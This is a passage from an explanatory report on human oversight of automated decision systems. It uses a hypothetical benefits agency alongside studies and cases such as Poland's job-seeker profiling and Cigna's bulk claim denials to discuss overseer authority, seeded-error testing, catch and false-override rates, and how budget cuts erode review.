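Overseers can also practise on the system's own past mistakes. A trainer might give officers 20 old files, some with wrong recommendations, and discuss each one with them after they decide it. The back-pay refusal would be a good example, because officers would learn both a rule that the system gets wrong and where to look in the file. This is more specific than telling officers that AI makes mistakes, which they already know.

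Goulas and colleagues recommend training teachers in the error patterns of AI systems, but they didn't test this. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2023 study by Kunar and Watson in which presenting a detection system as fallible helped people detect cancers. But the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of AI training and still followed wrong suggestions. Giving officers cases that contain known mistakes might work better than lectures, because they have to find the mistakes themselves, but that is an untested guess.

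The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions to build trust in the system. Introductions to new software usually do much the same, because the provider demonstrates it on cases where it works. A deployer could instead include wrong recommendations among the first files that new overseers see. It should also include plenty of correct ones, because officers who practise only on mistakes may learn to distrust all of the system's recommendations, most of which are right.

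## Giving overseers information and authority

A well-trained benefits officer can still let the back-pay refusal through. The bank statement may be missing from the screen, or a manager may have told staff to leave the system's recommendations alone. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer can effectively reduce the risks of an AI system if and only if they have:

- *causal power*, meaning that they can change the system or its effects
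- *epistemic access*, meaning that they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it
- *self-control*, meaning that they can decide on an action and carry it out
- *fitting intentions*, meaning that they want to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to the interests of users and others.

Competence isn't on the list. Sterz and colleagues expect competent people to meet the conditions more often, but a competent officer who lacks any one of them can fail:

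| What is missing | How a competent officer fails | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The officer changes "refuse" to "grant", but the refusal letter has already gone out | Case histories |
| Epistemic access | The screen shows "monthly income above the limit" and a total, but not the bank statement | Experiments on what reviewers see, with mixed results |
| Self-control | The officer means to read every statement, but their attention has drifted by the thirtieth file | Experiments on vigilance and approval fatigue |
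| Fitting intentions | The officer recognises the back pay but confirms the refusal to please a manager who wants to cut spending | Interviews, and some experiments on bias |

Researchers have tested parts of this, but Sterz and colleagues support the claim that the four conditions are together enough by conceptual argument. The claim would be hard to test because they require "sufficient" knowledge and deliberately leave the word vague, so that it can fit both a factory robot and a university admissions system. If an officer who seemed to meet all four conditions still missed the back pay, one could say that their knowledge hadn't been sufficient. The conditions are therefore more useful for working out why oversight failed than for predicting how many errors an officer will catch.

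Some overseers have what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", which only seem to let them influence the system. A stop button that doesn't work is a pseudo-option, and an advisory role can be one too. In 2020, the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

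### Looking beyond the system's own account

A message like "monthly income above the limit" can accurately describe how the system reached its answer but leave out the fact that makes the answer wrong. The officer needs the source file, such as the bank statement, to find that fact, and sometimes has to phone the applicant.

An explanation without the source file can even do harm. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose a treatment. Some descriptions came with a recommendation from a machine-learning system and one of several kinds of explanation. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it matched specialists' consensus. Overall, the recommendations didn't significantly improve the clinicians' choices. When a recommendation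 was wrong and came with a simple explanation, the clinicians did worse than with no recommendation.

That experiment used written cases and a system much older than today's models, but the concern it raised is still relevant. In a published reply, *When is accuracy off-target?*, McCradden (2021) argued that clinicians most need to be able to recognise and reject wrong predictions, and that explainability may not deliver what it promises. Recent explanations can help, but mostly when the system is right, as in the experiment by Xu and colleagues with two candidate answers.

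Officers also need to know how uncertain each recommendation is. The EDPS recommends that systems provide confidence scores. Suppose the benefits system gives low scores to 200 of the day's 1,000 recommendations, and 30 of its 50 errors are among them. Then 15% of the low-scoring recommendations are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the others, so an officer with a spare hour should spend it reviewing the low-scoring ones. But the remaining 20 errors have high scores. The back-pay refusal could easily be one of them, because a system that counts every deposit as income may assign back pay the same score as wages.

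Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a way to act on uncertainty automatically. The system proposes a set of answers that includes the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person picks one. On some tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they had to choose from the set. This would work less well at the benefits agency, where there are only two possible answers. If the agency chose a probability of 95%, up to about 50 of the day's sets could leave out the right answer. A set containing only the wrong answer would never reach an officer.

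The reviewer should also see any evidence against the recommendation, because a list of the factors behind a refusal is one-sided by design. Next to "refuse", the screen could show that the March deposit was the only one of its kind in twelve months and didn't come from the current employer. The officer would still have to check this, but would know which line to read.

The order in which officers see things may matter too. Sterz and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people who have seen a system's output mainly notice information that fits it. One remedy is to make reviewers think about a case for a while before they decide, although people like the system less when they have to. Another is to hide the output until reviewers have made up their own minds. Both are plausible, but judging first didn't protect physicians from a failing system in the heart-sound trial by Schlicker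 and colleagues. The agency could still open each case on the bank statement and put the recommendation on the next screen, which would take little effort, but it shouldn't count on this to catch errors.

### Experts who regraded every test

Experts who have the right information may still not know what they are supposed to do with it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that had marked student tests in psychology or programming. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and often frustrating. One participant blamed the layout of the answers: "I reverted to old habits of grading exams."

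After discussing the task, participants preferred to check only some of the tests, such as those with full marks or none, or those of students who would fail because the AI had been too strict. They said they needed a clear role, an understanding of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, a sense of contributing something meaningful, and contact with other overseers. When they then designed their own screens on paper, two of the four groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each test. Faas and colleagues similarly suggest a screen with a button for changing a mark but none for accepting it, so that overseers aren't tempted to regrade everything.

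That is reasonable if the overseer's job is to look for patterns or check a sample. But the benefits agency wants its officers to judge every refusal by deciding the case afresh. Without an "accept" button, an auditor also couldn't tell whether an officer had approved a refusal or nobody had opened it. The study was small and didn't test whether the paper designs help people catch errors. It does show that experts told to "oversee" a system can be unsure whether to redo the work, sample it or look for weak spots, so the deployer should specify which.

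### The Polish advisers who rarely used their authority

Overseers who know their role may still not use their authority. In Poland's former system for sorting job seekers, frontline staff interviewed each person at a computer. According to GISWatch, each entry received a score from 0 to 8, and the result determined the person's profile and what help they could apply for. Almost a third of Poland's unemployed ended up in the group "lacking employment potential", which shut them out of most programmes.

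Advisers could change the profile, but they accepted it in 99.4% of cases. They were overworked, and some managers discouraged changes. An adviser might have known that a job seeker belonged in another group and still have had good reasons to leave the profile unchanged.

A high rate of agreement limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected, though it doesn't prove that they are careless. If officers at the benefits agency accepted 99.4% of recommendations, they would change six a day. Even if all six changes were right, 44 of the day's 50 wrong recommendations would still stand.

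It is hard to say how many of the Polish profiles were wrong, because someone would have to decide what help each person should have received. There is reason to suspect that many were, because the statistical analysis *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?", 2021) found that the algorithm didn't meet basic standards for data quality or for choosing and using a statistical model.

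Job seekers could not easily point out mistakes, because the authorities kept the scoring confidential. Someone who knew which answer had lost them points could have told the adviser why it was wrong. According to HIIG, a German internet research institute, the interview questions became public only after the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, intervened. The scoring rules became public later, after a court judgment. The foundation, which had gathered statistics from 100 employment offices and interviewed officials and job seekers, recommended a right to appeal against the profile. Poland eventually withdrew the system after a ruling by its Constitutional Tribunal (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*).

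### Professionals with fair and unfair recommendations

If the Polish advisers had used their authority more, the results would have depended on what they used it for. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) studied this in an experiment for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the Joint Research Centre's report on hiring and lending. They first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do sums for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. Then 1,411 recruiters and bankers each chose between pairs of these people 12 times. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower had repaid more.

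About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw those of a "generic" system that used both, and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had. The main results were:

- *Following the AI.* Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. They followed the fair system no more often than the generic one.
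- *Performance.* Bankers with the generic system got back 110 points on average for a loan of 100, about the same as the 109 without AI. They would have got 120 by always following it.
- *Bias without AI.* A woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical man. Professionals were also about 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country.
- *Bias with AI.* The generic system shifted choices towards men and Germans. The fair system reduced the gender gap, but German professionals' bias against Italians remained.

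The size of the shift towards men is unclear. The report's summary and an earlier paper by the same team, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe a new bias against women, but one of the report's detailed analyses describes only a reduced bias against men.

These professionals mostly ignored the recommendations, and they overrode the fair system partly to follow their own preferences. A deployer that gives overseers more freedom to override should therefore review their overrides as well as their confirmations. Other people may be easier to influence. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people's hiring choices mirrored the AI's bias. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to detect unconscious bias.

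The Joint Research Centre's task also gave professionals little information to base a judgment on. They saw six facts about each applicant, such as age, income and an interview score, and had no file to read. A benefits officer who can check an applicant's bank statement has a much better chance of noticing that a recommendation is wrong.

### Whose interests overseers serve

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) highlights the finding that professionals often put company interests before fairness. This finding comes from interviews with 13 volunteers and workshops with seven of them, so it is weak evidence of how common the attitude is. When the researchers asked all 1,411 professionals in the study to weigh fairness against efficiency, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

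Still, the interviews show that someone can have the wrong intentions for the role without ill will. Participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were reluctant to question its guidelines. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. Most didn't know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

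The conflict arose in the experiment because the generic system predicted performance better. A banker who always followed it would have got back 120 points per loan, compared with 115 from the fair system. The researchers caution that they had no separate data for testing the two systems. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the ranking. An employer can reduce this conflict by having someone else correct the unfairness, or by stating in writing which aim comes first.

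### When the overseer takes the blame

An overseer may get the blame for an error that they had too little power or information to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people hold someone responsible for a system's behaviour even though that person had limited control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. EPIC, which hosted a session on Elish's work, notes that this can happen by accident or on purpose.

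A few famous accidents can't show how often this happens, but the conditions from Sterz and colleagues can help separate fair blame from unfair. They argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if that person has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, though they don't offer this as a legal definition. If an officer had the bank statement, enough time and the authority to grant the application, but didn't bother to look, the officer is responsible for the wrong refusal. If the screen showed only a monthly total and the officer couldn't see more, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the screen or bought a system without the file, even if the officer's name is on the letter.

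Overseers may also feel less responsible than they are. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, which found that decision-makers don't necessarily feel guilty when they follow a biased algorithm. Asking officers to justify their decisions might make them more careful. But Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. The agency could avoid this by asking officers for a one-sentence reason both when they confirm a refusal and when they change it.

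### A checklist for auditors

An auditor can check most of these conditions from records and interviews, but interviews alone aren't enough. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals' own accounts of how much they had relied on the AI had no significant relation to how often they followed it. The auditor should therefore ask about particular recent cases, speak to officers without their managers present, and compare the answers with the records. The auditor should also report any necessary records that the deployer doesn't keep.

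| What to establish | Records to examine | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| An override changes the outcome | 20 recent overrides, traced to the letters that the agency sent | "What happened the last time you disagreed with the system?" |
| Overriding is no harder than confirming | The steps, forms and approvals that each requires | "Whose permission do you need?" |
| Managers accept overrides | Staff guidance, managers' emails and override rates by team | Ask officers and managers separately when an officer should override |
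| Officers use the source file | Access logs for 50 confirmed refusals, to see whether anyone opened the bank statement | Have an officer find the evidence for one refusal while the auditor watches |
| Officers understand uncertainty | Figures on how often recommendations with each confidence score are right | "What does a score of 82 mean?" |
| Officers see evidence against the recommendation | The original screen for a refusal that an appeal later overturned | "What on this screen could have changed your mind?" |
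| Officers can stay attentive | Rotas, breaks and the number of files that officers review in a row | "When do you find it hardest to concentrate?" |
| Officers don't gain from approving wrong outputs | Bonus rules, appraisal forms and each officer's other duties | "What does your manager praise people for?" |
| Blame matches control | Complaints and disciplinary files from recent serious errors | "Who would have to answer for a wrong refusal, and could they have prevented it?" |

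## Testing whether overseers catch wrong decisions

An auditor might learn from those records that the benefits agency's officers have the bank statement, enough time and the authority to change a refusal, but still wouldn't know how many wrong refusals the officers catch. Finding that out requires comparing the officers' decisions with the right answers.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect and correct wrong outputs. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can tick every item even if its oversight doesn't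 work. Tests need staff who know how to run studies of people, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. The paper suggests combining the two, for instance by testing when a checklist gives an unclear result.

That rule would miss some of the worst overseers. An officer who has taken the course, can define automation bias and knows where the stop button is, but confirms every file without reading it, would still get a clear result on the checklist. The agency should test its officers even when their checklist results are good. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, argues for testing oversight in every high-risk use, but the Act doesn't require this.

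### Catch rate and false-override rate

A test should measure both the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches, and the false-override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. Both matter because people can make an automated system's results worse by accepting its suggestions blindly or by rejecting them on principle, as CNIL's *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024) points out.

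Suppose three groups of officers each review the same 1,000 recommendations in a day, of which 50 are wrong and 950 are right. (All the figures in this example are invented, and the fractions are averages over many days.)

| Officers | Catch rate | False-override rate | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Errors left | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 39 | 4.9% |
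| Hurried | 15% | 0.5% | 7.5 | 4.75 | 47.25 | 1.2% |
| Overriding 5% at random | 5% | 5% | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 | 5% |

The careful officers catch 60% of the errors but reduce the total number by only 22%, from 50 to 39. Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a small false-override rate adds many new errors. Review reduces the total only if the catch rate is more than 19 times the false-override rate. For officers who catch 60%, the break-even false-override rate is about 3.2%.

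The break-even point moves when the system changes. If the provider improved the system so that only 10 recommendations a day were wrong, officers with the same two rates would correct 6 of them and wrongly override about 20 correct ones, leaving 24 errors, compared with 10 if they overrode nothing. Officers might override less as the system got better, but the agency would have to test them again to know. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes re-evaluating the oversight arrangements after each update to the system. Langer and colleagues also mention staff changes as a possible reason to retest, but treat the right frequency as an open question.

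Counting all errors equally can also hide whom they affect. If the day's errors are 25 wrong grants and 25 wrong refusals, officers who catch 22 of the wrong grants and 8 of the wrong refusals have an overall catch rate of 60%, but a rate of only 32% for refusals. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a reason to expect such gaps, because it found that some employers' hiring managers weighed up successful candidates' responses but rejected low-scoring candidates with a click. The agency should calculate both rates separately for grants and refusals.

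### Why the override rate shows so little

The override rate, the share of all recommendations that officers change, is the easiest figure to collect. The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 consultation draft suggested tracking it as a simple starting point, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. The EDPS lists it as a possible performance indicator, alongside the rate at which overseers detect errors.

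In the example, the careful officers and the random ones have almost the same override rate, 4.9% and 5%, but the random ones leave more than twice as many errors. If a manager told the hurried officers to raise their override rate from 1.2% to 5%, they could comply by changing files at random.

An auditor who checked only whether the overrides were right would spot the random officers, because just 5% of their overrides are right. But the careful and hurried officers would look equally accurate, with 61% of overrides right in both groups (30 of 49 for the careful officers and 7.5 of 12.25 for the hurried ones). These two groups differ in the files they confirmed, where the careful officers missed 20 errors and the hurried ones missed 42.5, so the auditor has to read some of those files too.

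A sudden change in the override rate is a useful warning. If the rate fell from 4.9% to 1.2% in a month, either the system would have improved or the officers would have stopped reading properly, and someone should find out which.

### Seeded errors

The agency could place seeded errors (known wrong outputs) among real files like this:

1. A panel takes a closed file, such as one that an appeal body has decided, and agrees on the right answer.
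2. Staff change the names and dates, and attach a wrong recommendation.
3. The file goes into an officer's queue at a random position, looking like any other.
4. The agency records the officer's decision, how long it took and whether the officer opened the bank statement.
5. Software stops the letter and the payment, and the officer later learns the right answer.

The main advantage is that the agency knows the right answer in advance, which it doesn't for the system's real errors.

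AESIA recommends a version of this that it calls "forced error". The provider supplies a mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs, and describes it in the manuals. The deployer uses this mode before launch and in training, and analyses how people respond. In the guide's benefits example, the system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit the family's income and needs. The official must notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and give the right range. Asking for the range is sensible because an official could otherwise pass by marking every proposal as wrong.

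AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because they could cause a real error in live use. The EDPS checklist is more permissive and includes running regular "anomaly injections" and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, whenever an organisation can do this without affecting individuals or making operators perform worse.

Officers in a test environment know they are being tested, so their results may be better than their ordinary work. Live seeding avoids this but depends on step 5. If each of the agency's 25 officers got one seeded file a day and caught 60% of them, they would miss ten a day, and without a reliable block the agency could send ten wrong letters. The agency could guard against this by giving seeded files case numbers that its letter and payment systems reject. With that safeguard, live seeding seems reasonable for the agency. It would be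 much harder to justify in an emergency department, because doctors would have less time for real patients while they dealt with invented ones.

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance for auditors, suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information if they disagree with the AI. The wording is unclear, but the aim may be to test whether reviewers will abandon a correct decision. At the agency, an officer who changed the back-pay refusal might then see the message "98% confident that this deposit is income". This would be worth testing, because some physicians in the heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues lost confidence in their first answers even though those answers were as good as before.

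The draft European standard on human oversight has a clause called "Testing for automation bias". The clause probably doesn't set out a detailed method, because the contents list published by DIN puts it on the same page as the clause on awareness and the start of the next topic. A test for automation bias alone would also be incomplete, because officers who reject recommendations on principle would do very well on it, even though they would reject many correct ones.

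The technician needs a different test. The agency could freeze the feed of wage records on a copy of the dashboard and time how long the technician takes to notice. A technician who noticed within two minutes would have shown that they were good at operational monitoring, but not that they could recognise a wrong refusal.

### Designing fair and realistic seeds

Officers will catch nearly every seeded error if the errors are obvious, such as a monthly income with three extra zeros. The agency should instead copy mistakes that the system has made, in roughly the same proportions. It should also seed errors in different kinds of task. According to The Parliament Magazine, people may rely on an algorithm too much or too little depending on whether a task seems objective or subjective. The catch rate for income calculations may therefore not predict the rate for hardship claims. Even realistic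 seeds leave some kinds of error untested, because the agency can only copy errors that somebody has already found.

Officers also talk to each other, so the agency should retire each seeded file after a few uses. It shouldn't test officers on files they trained on, because the results would then reflect their memory.

It would be fairer to tell officers that seeded files exist, without saying when they will appear. Officers who found out about a secret test might reasonably feel that the agency had tricked them. Knowing about the test may also make officers read more carefully. The EDPS counts this as a benefit, and lists injected anomalies among its "vigilance aids", which keep operators attentive. But the extra care complicates the measurement, because the catch rate may fall if the agency stops seeding.

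Some files have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once. If three senior officers read a hardship claim separately and disagree, the agency shouldn't use it as a seeded error. It could instead test whether officers recognise that the claim is borderline and refer it to someone else. The agency should state that its catch rate covers only files with an agreed answer, and those may be the easier part of an officer's work.

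### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another officer decides a sample of files without seeing the system's recommendation or the first officer's decision. The sample contains the system's real errors, including kinds that nobody thought to seed, and the review can reveal false overrides as well as missed errors. The EDPS gives 10% of logged decisions as an example sampling rate and wants the sample to include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

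For the benefits agency, 10% is 100 files a day. About five of these would have a wrong recommendation, so the agency would need 20 working days to collect 100 real errors. It could seed the same number in four working days.

The second officer also makes mistakes. Suppose second officers decide 95% of files correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated to the first officers'. If careful first officers had reviewed 1,000 files and left 39 errors, the second officers would disagree with them about 85 times and be wrong in 48 of those cases. An agency that treated the second decision as the truth would count about 85 errors by its first officers instead of 39. It needs a third person to settle disagreements, and the EDPS checklist includes a documented tie-breaker.

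Blind review also misses mistakes that both officers share. If the agency's training had wrongly taught everyone that back pay counts as income, both officers would refuse the applicant and the review would record an agreement.

### Comparison with later outcomes

Later outcomes can reveal shared mistakes because they come from outside the review. An appeal body that knows the back-pay rule would overturn the refusal even if every officer at the agency had agreed with it. A hospital can check whether patients whose scans looked clear later turned out to have the disease. In the Dagstuhl report, Langer and colleagues list long-term outcomes among the possible measures of oversight, along with a comparison of the system's performance with and without oversight.

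But outcomes become known late, and only for some cases. Suppose 10 of the 20 errors the careful officers miss each day are wrong refusals, and a fifth of those applicants appeal. Appeals would then reveal two of the 20 errors, perhaps six months later. A fall in successful appeals could mean either that officers are making better decisions or that applicants have given up appealing.

The agency could reasonably use seeded errors to measure its regular catch rate, blind review to find false overrides and unfamiliar errors, and appeals to find rules that its own staff have misunderstood.

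### How many cases a test needs

If officers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, their measured catch rate is 60% with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If they catch 18 of 30, the measured rate is still 60%, but the margin is about 18 points, so the true rate could easily be as low as 42% or as high as 78%. The usual formula for this 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of seeded errors. Halving the margin requires four times as many seeded errors.

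At one seeded file a day, each officer would see 30 in six weeks, and the 25 officers together would see 750. That is enough to judge the team but not to rank individuals. If every officer had a true catch rate of 60%, the highest scorer would typically catch about 23 of 30 and the lowest about 13 by luck alone, so a manager would be wrong to reward the first and discipline the second.

The false-override rate needs a larger sample because the break-even point is so low. If officers wrongly change 2 of 100 correct recommendations, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%. They would wrongly change about two correct recommendations a day at the low end and more than 66 at the high end, where the agency would be better off without them. Reducing the margin of error to one percentage point takes about 750 correct recommendations, or roughly eight days of the 10% sample.

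Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts is a published example of a seeded-error test. With more than 1,000 testers, its refusal rate has a margin of error of only about two points. But Anthropic hired the testers for the experiment, so a deployer can't assume that its own staff would do the same. AESIA, the EDPS and the ICO recommend tests, but their documents contain no results. A deployer that publishes its own results should give both rates and the number of cases behind each, and explain how it chose the seeded errors, because a 90% catch rate means little if reviewers saw only ten obvious errors.

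### When to retrain, redesign or withdraw

The agency should decide what counts as a pass before it runs the test. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation could later justify almost any arrangement as the best possible. The ICO expects a test plan to state the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance.

Nobody can derive the pass mark from data alone. In its 2025 briefing, the EDPS defined effective oversight as having a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Even the hurried officers arguably meet that definition by reducing the day's errors from 50 to 47.25. Langer and colleagues note in their Dagstuhl report that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgment. The agency's leaders should make that judgment openly, since the remaining errors will affect applicants.

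Suppose an agency requires overseers to catch at least 50% of wrong decisions. Catching 15 out of 100 is a clear failure, because the margin of error is about seven points. Catching 18 out of 30 is too uncertain to count as a pass or a failure, so the agency should continue testing.

After a failure, the agency has to find out why officers missed the errors. Testing operators periodically without the system, as the EDPS recommends, can help. The agency could give the seeded files to other officers with no recommendation attached. If those officers get 90% right, while officers who saw the wrong recommendation get 60% right, the recommendation is probably misleading people who would otherwise decide correctly. If both groups get about 60% right, officers more likely lack the knowledge or information they need.

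| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Officers get the files wrong even without a recommendation, and the evidence is on the screen | They don't know the rule | Retrain them, then test again with new files |
| Officers get the files wrong even without a recommendation, and the evidence isn't on the screen | They can't see what they need | Redesign the screen |
| Officers get the files right alone but wrong with the system | Automation bias or haste | Redesign the work, starting with the number of files per officer |
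| One officer does much worse than colleagues in several rounds | A gap in that officer's knowledge or effort | Retrain the officer and review their past decisions again |
| The false-override rate is above the break-even point | Too much distrust, or confusion about the rules | Retrain with right recommendations as well as wrong ones |
| Officers with the system still make more errors than officers alone, even after changes | The system doesn't suit the task | Withdraw it |

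Retraining can backfire if it only makes officers more suspicious. Gaube and colleagues describe overseers as gathering evidence until they have enough to justify stepping in. An officer who needs less evidence to step in will catch more errors but also change more right answers. If a stern warning raised the careful officers' catch rate from 60% to 70% and their false-override rate from 2% to 4%, they would fix 35 errors and make 38 right answers wrong. The agency would have 53 errors, three more than if nobody had reviewed anything. Showing officers the source of each deposit could raise the catch rate without causing more false overrides.

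Before withdrawing the system, the agency should compare it with officers working alone. If officers alone would make 30 wrong decisions in 1,000, compared with 39 when the system is used, the agency should return to the old process unless the time the system saves justifies the extra errors.

A high catch rate doesn't justify keeping a bad system. The EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly shouldn't go into production until its risks have been properly mitigated. It doesn't define "frequent", but if officers keep correcting the same back-pay mistake, the agency should ask the provider to fix it.

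The ICO suggests having a fallback, such as manual review when automated results fall below acceptable levels, and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the system. The agency should rehearse the fallback to confirm that enough officers can still decide applications unaided.

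## What careful review costs and how budgets shorten it

Suppose the benefits agency's careful officers spend 12 minutes on each file and its hurried officers spend 90 seconds. An officer can read files for about six hours a day and costs €40 an hour. (These figures are invented, like the error rates in the agency's tests.) At the careful pace, each of the agency's 25 officers would need eight hours to read their 40 files a day. The agency would need 34 officers to read the same number of files in six hours a day.

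| For 1,000 files a day | 12 minutes a file | 90 seconds a file |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 200 hours | 25 hours |
| Officers needed | 34 | 5 |
| Cost | €8,000 | €1,000 |
| Errors fixed | 30 | 7.5 |
| Right answers spoiled | 19 | 4.75 |
| Errors left, out of 50 at the start | 39 | 47.25 |

Careful review costs €7,000 more a day. It corrects 22.5 more of the system's errors, at about €311 each. But careful officers also change more right answers to wrong ones, so total errors fall by only 8.25, which works out to about €848 for each error avoided.

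Whether €848 is a good price depends on the harm an error does. If the benefit is €900 a month and a successful appeal takes six months, a wrongly refused applicant goes without €5,400 in the meantime and may fall behind on the rent, so €848 seems cheap by comparison.

However, few of those 8.25 errors are wrong refusals. Suppose the system makes 25 wrong refusals and 25 wrong grants a day, and officers' catch rates and false-override rates are the same for refusals and grants. Careful officers would correct 15 of the wrong refusals but wrongly overturn 13.5 correct grants, leaving 23.5 applicants wrongly refused. Hurried officers would leave about 24.6. The extra €7,000 would therefore prevent about one wrong refusal and seven wrong grants a day. The agency could protect far more applicants by having careful officers read only some of the files.

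### Why review is easy to cut

Over 220 working days, careful review costs the agency €1.54 million more than hurried review. Managers can see this cost in the accounts but not the errors that careful officers prevent, because applicants who get the right decision have no reason to write in. Measuring those prevented errors would require a test, which would also cost money.

Some errors look like savings in the accounts. If the agency wrongly refuses someone who doesn't appeal, it keeps €900 a month. A manager who considers only the budget therefore has a reason to look for wrong grants but not for wrong refusals.

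The agency also bought the system to save labour, and careful review cancels that saving. The manager who promised the savings will ask why the agency still needs the officers.

A manager could defend the cut by citing the cost per error removed. Compared with no review, hurried officers remove 2.75 errors for €1,000, or €364 each, while careful officers remove 11 for €8,000, or €727 each. Hurried review is cheaper by this measure, even though it leaves almost all the errors in place.

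UnitedHealthcare, a large US health insurer, appears to have reasoned similarly about labour. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained minutes of the company's 2021 meetings for a staff report published in October 2024. A company committee was considering a model that would approve some requests for care automatically and send others to staff. One factor in the model was how much money each automatic approval would save on staff review. Committee members later expressed concern about the cost of "increasing manual review rates". Automatic approvals don't necessarily harm patients, since they get the care they asked for, but it is more worrying when the company also saves labour on refusals.

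### From judgment to monitoring in six steps

An organisation can lose substantive judgment without anyone deciding to abolish it. At the benefits agency, it might happen like this:

| Step | What the agency changes | Daily cost of reading | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Officers spend 12 minutes on each file | €8,000 | |
| 1. Less time | Officers get six minutes | €4,000 | Phone calls to applicants |
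| 2. Output targets | Each officer must finish 240 files a day, or one every 90 seconds | €1,000 | A proper look at the bank statement |
| 3. Cheaper staff | Clerks at €24 an hour replace the officers | €600 | Knowledge of the back-pay rule |
| 4. More systems per person | The clerks also oversee a housing system, and have 45 seconds for each benefits file | €300 | Familiarity with how this system fails |
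| 5. Sampling | The clerks read one file in ten | €30 | Any chance of correcting the other 900 |
| 6. Monitoring only | The technician watches the refusal rate | €0 | All judgment of individual decisions |

The first two steps save €7,000 of the €8,000. At that point the agency still has qualified officers with full authority to change decisions, so an inspector who checked only their qualifications and job descriptions would find nothing wrong. The other four steps save just €1,000 between them, but they are harder to reverse, because the agency loses the people who could do the work. (Officers who stay but only confirm recommendations may also lose some of their skill.)

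Each step can seem reasonable when the agency takes it. Officers agree with most recommendations, so six minutes may seem like enough, and it may be. A clerk can check a form for completeness as well as an officer can. The agency would have to test its reviewers after each step to find out how much review quality it had lost.

The EDPS mentions the term "quasi-automation" for this result. Wagner used it in 2019 to describe people making decisions under the influence of a system's recommendations. The agency arguably reaches quasi-automation at the second step, although an officer's name still appears on every refusal.

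No single case documents all six steps. The best-known cases each involve some of them, and one insurer began with no review at all.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna, another large US health insurer, uses a process called PxDx to check claims after a patient has had a test or treatment. Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can sign the denial.

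In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on this process from internal records and interviews with former staff. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each. The denials took about 100 hours in total, and would have taken 60,000 hours at 12 minutes each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

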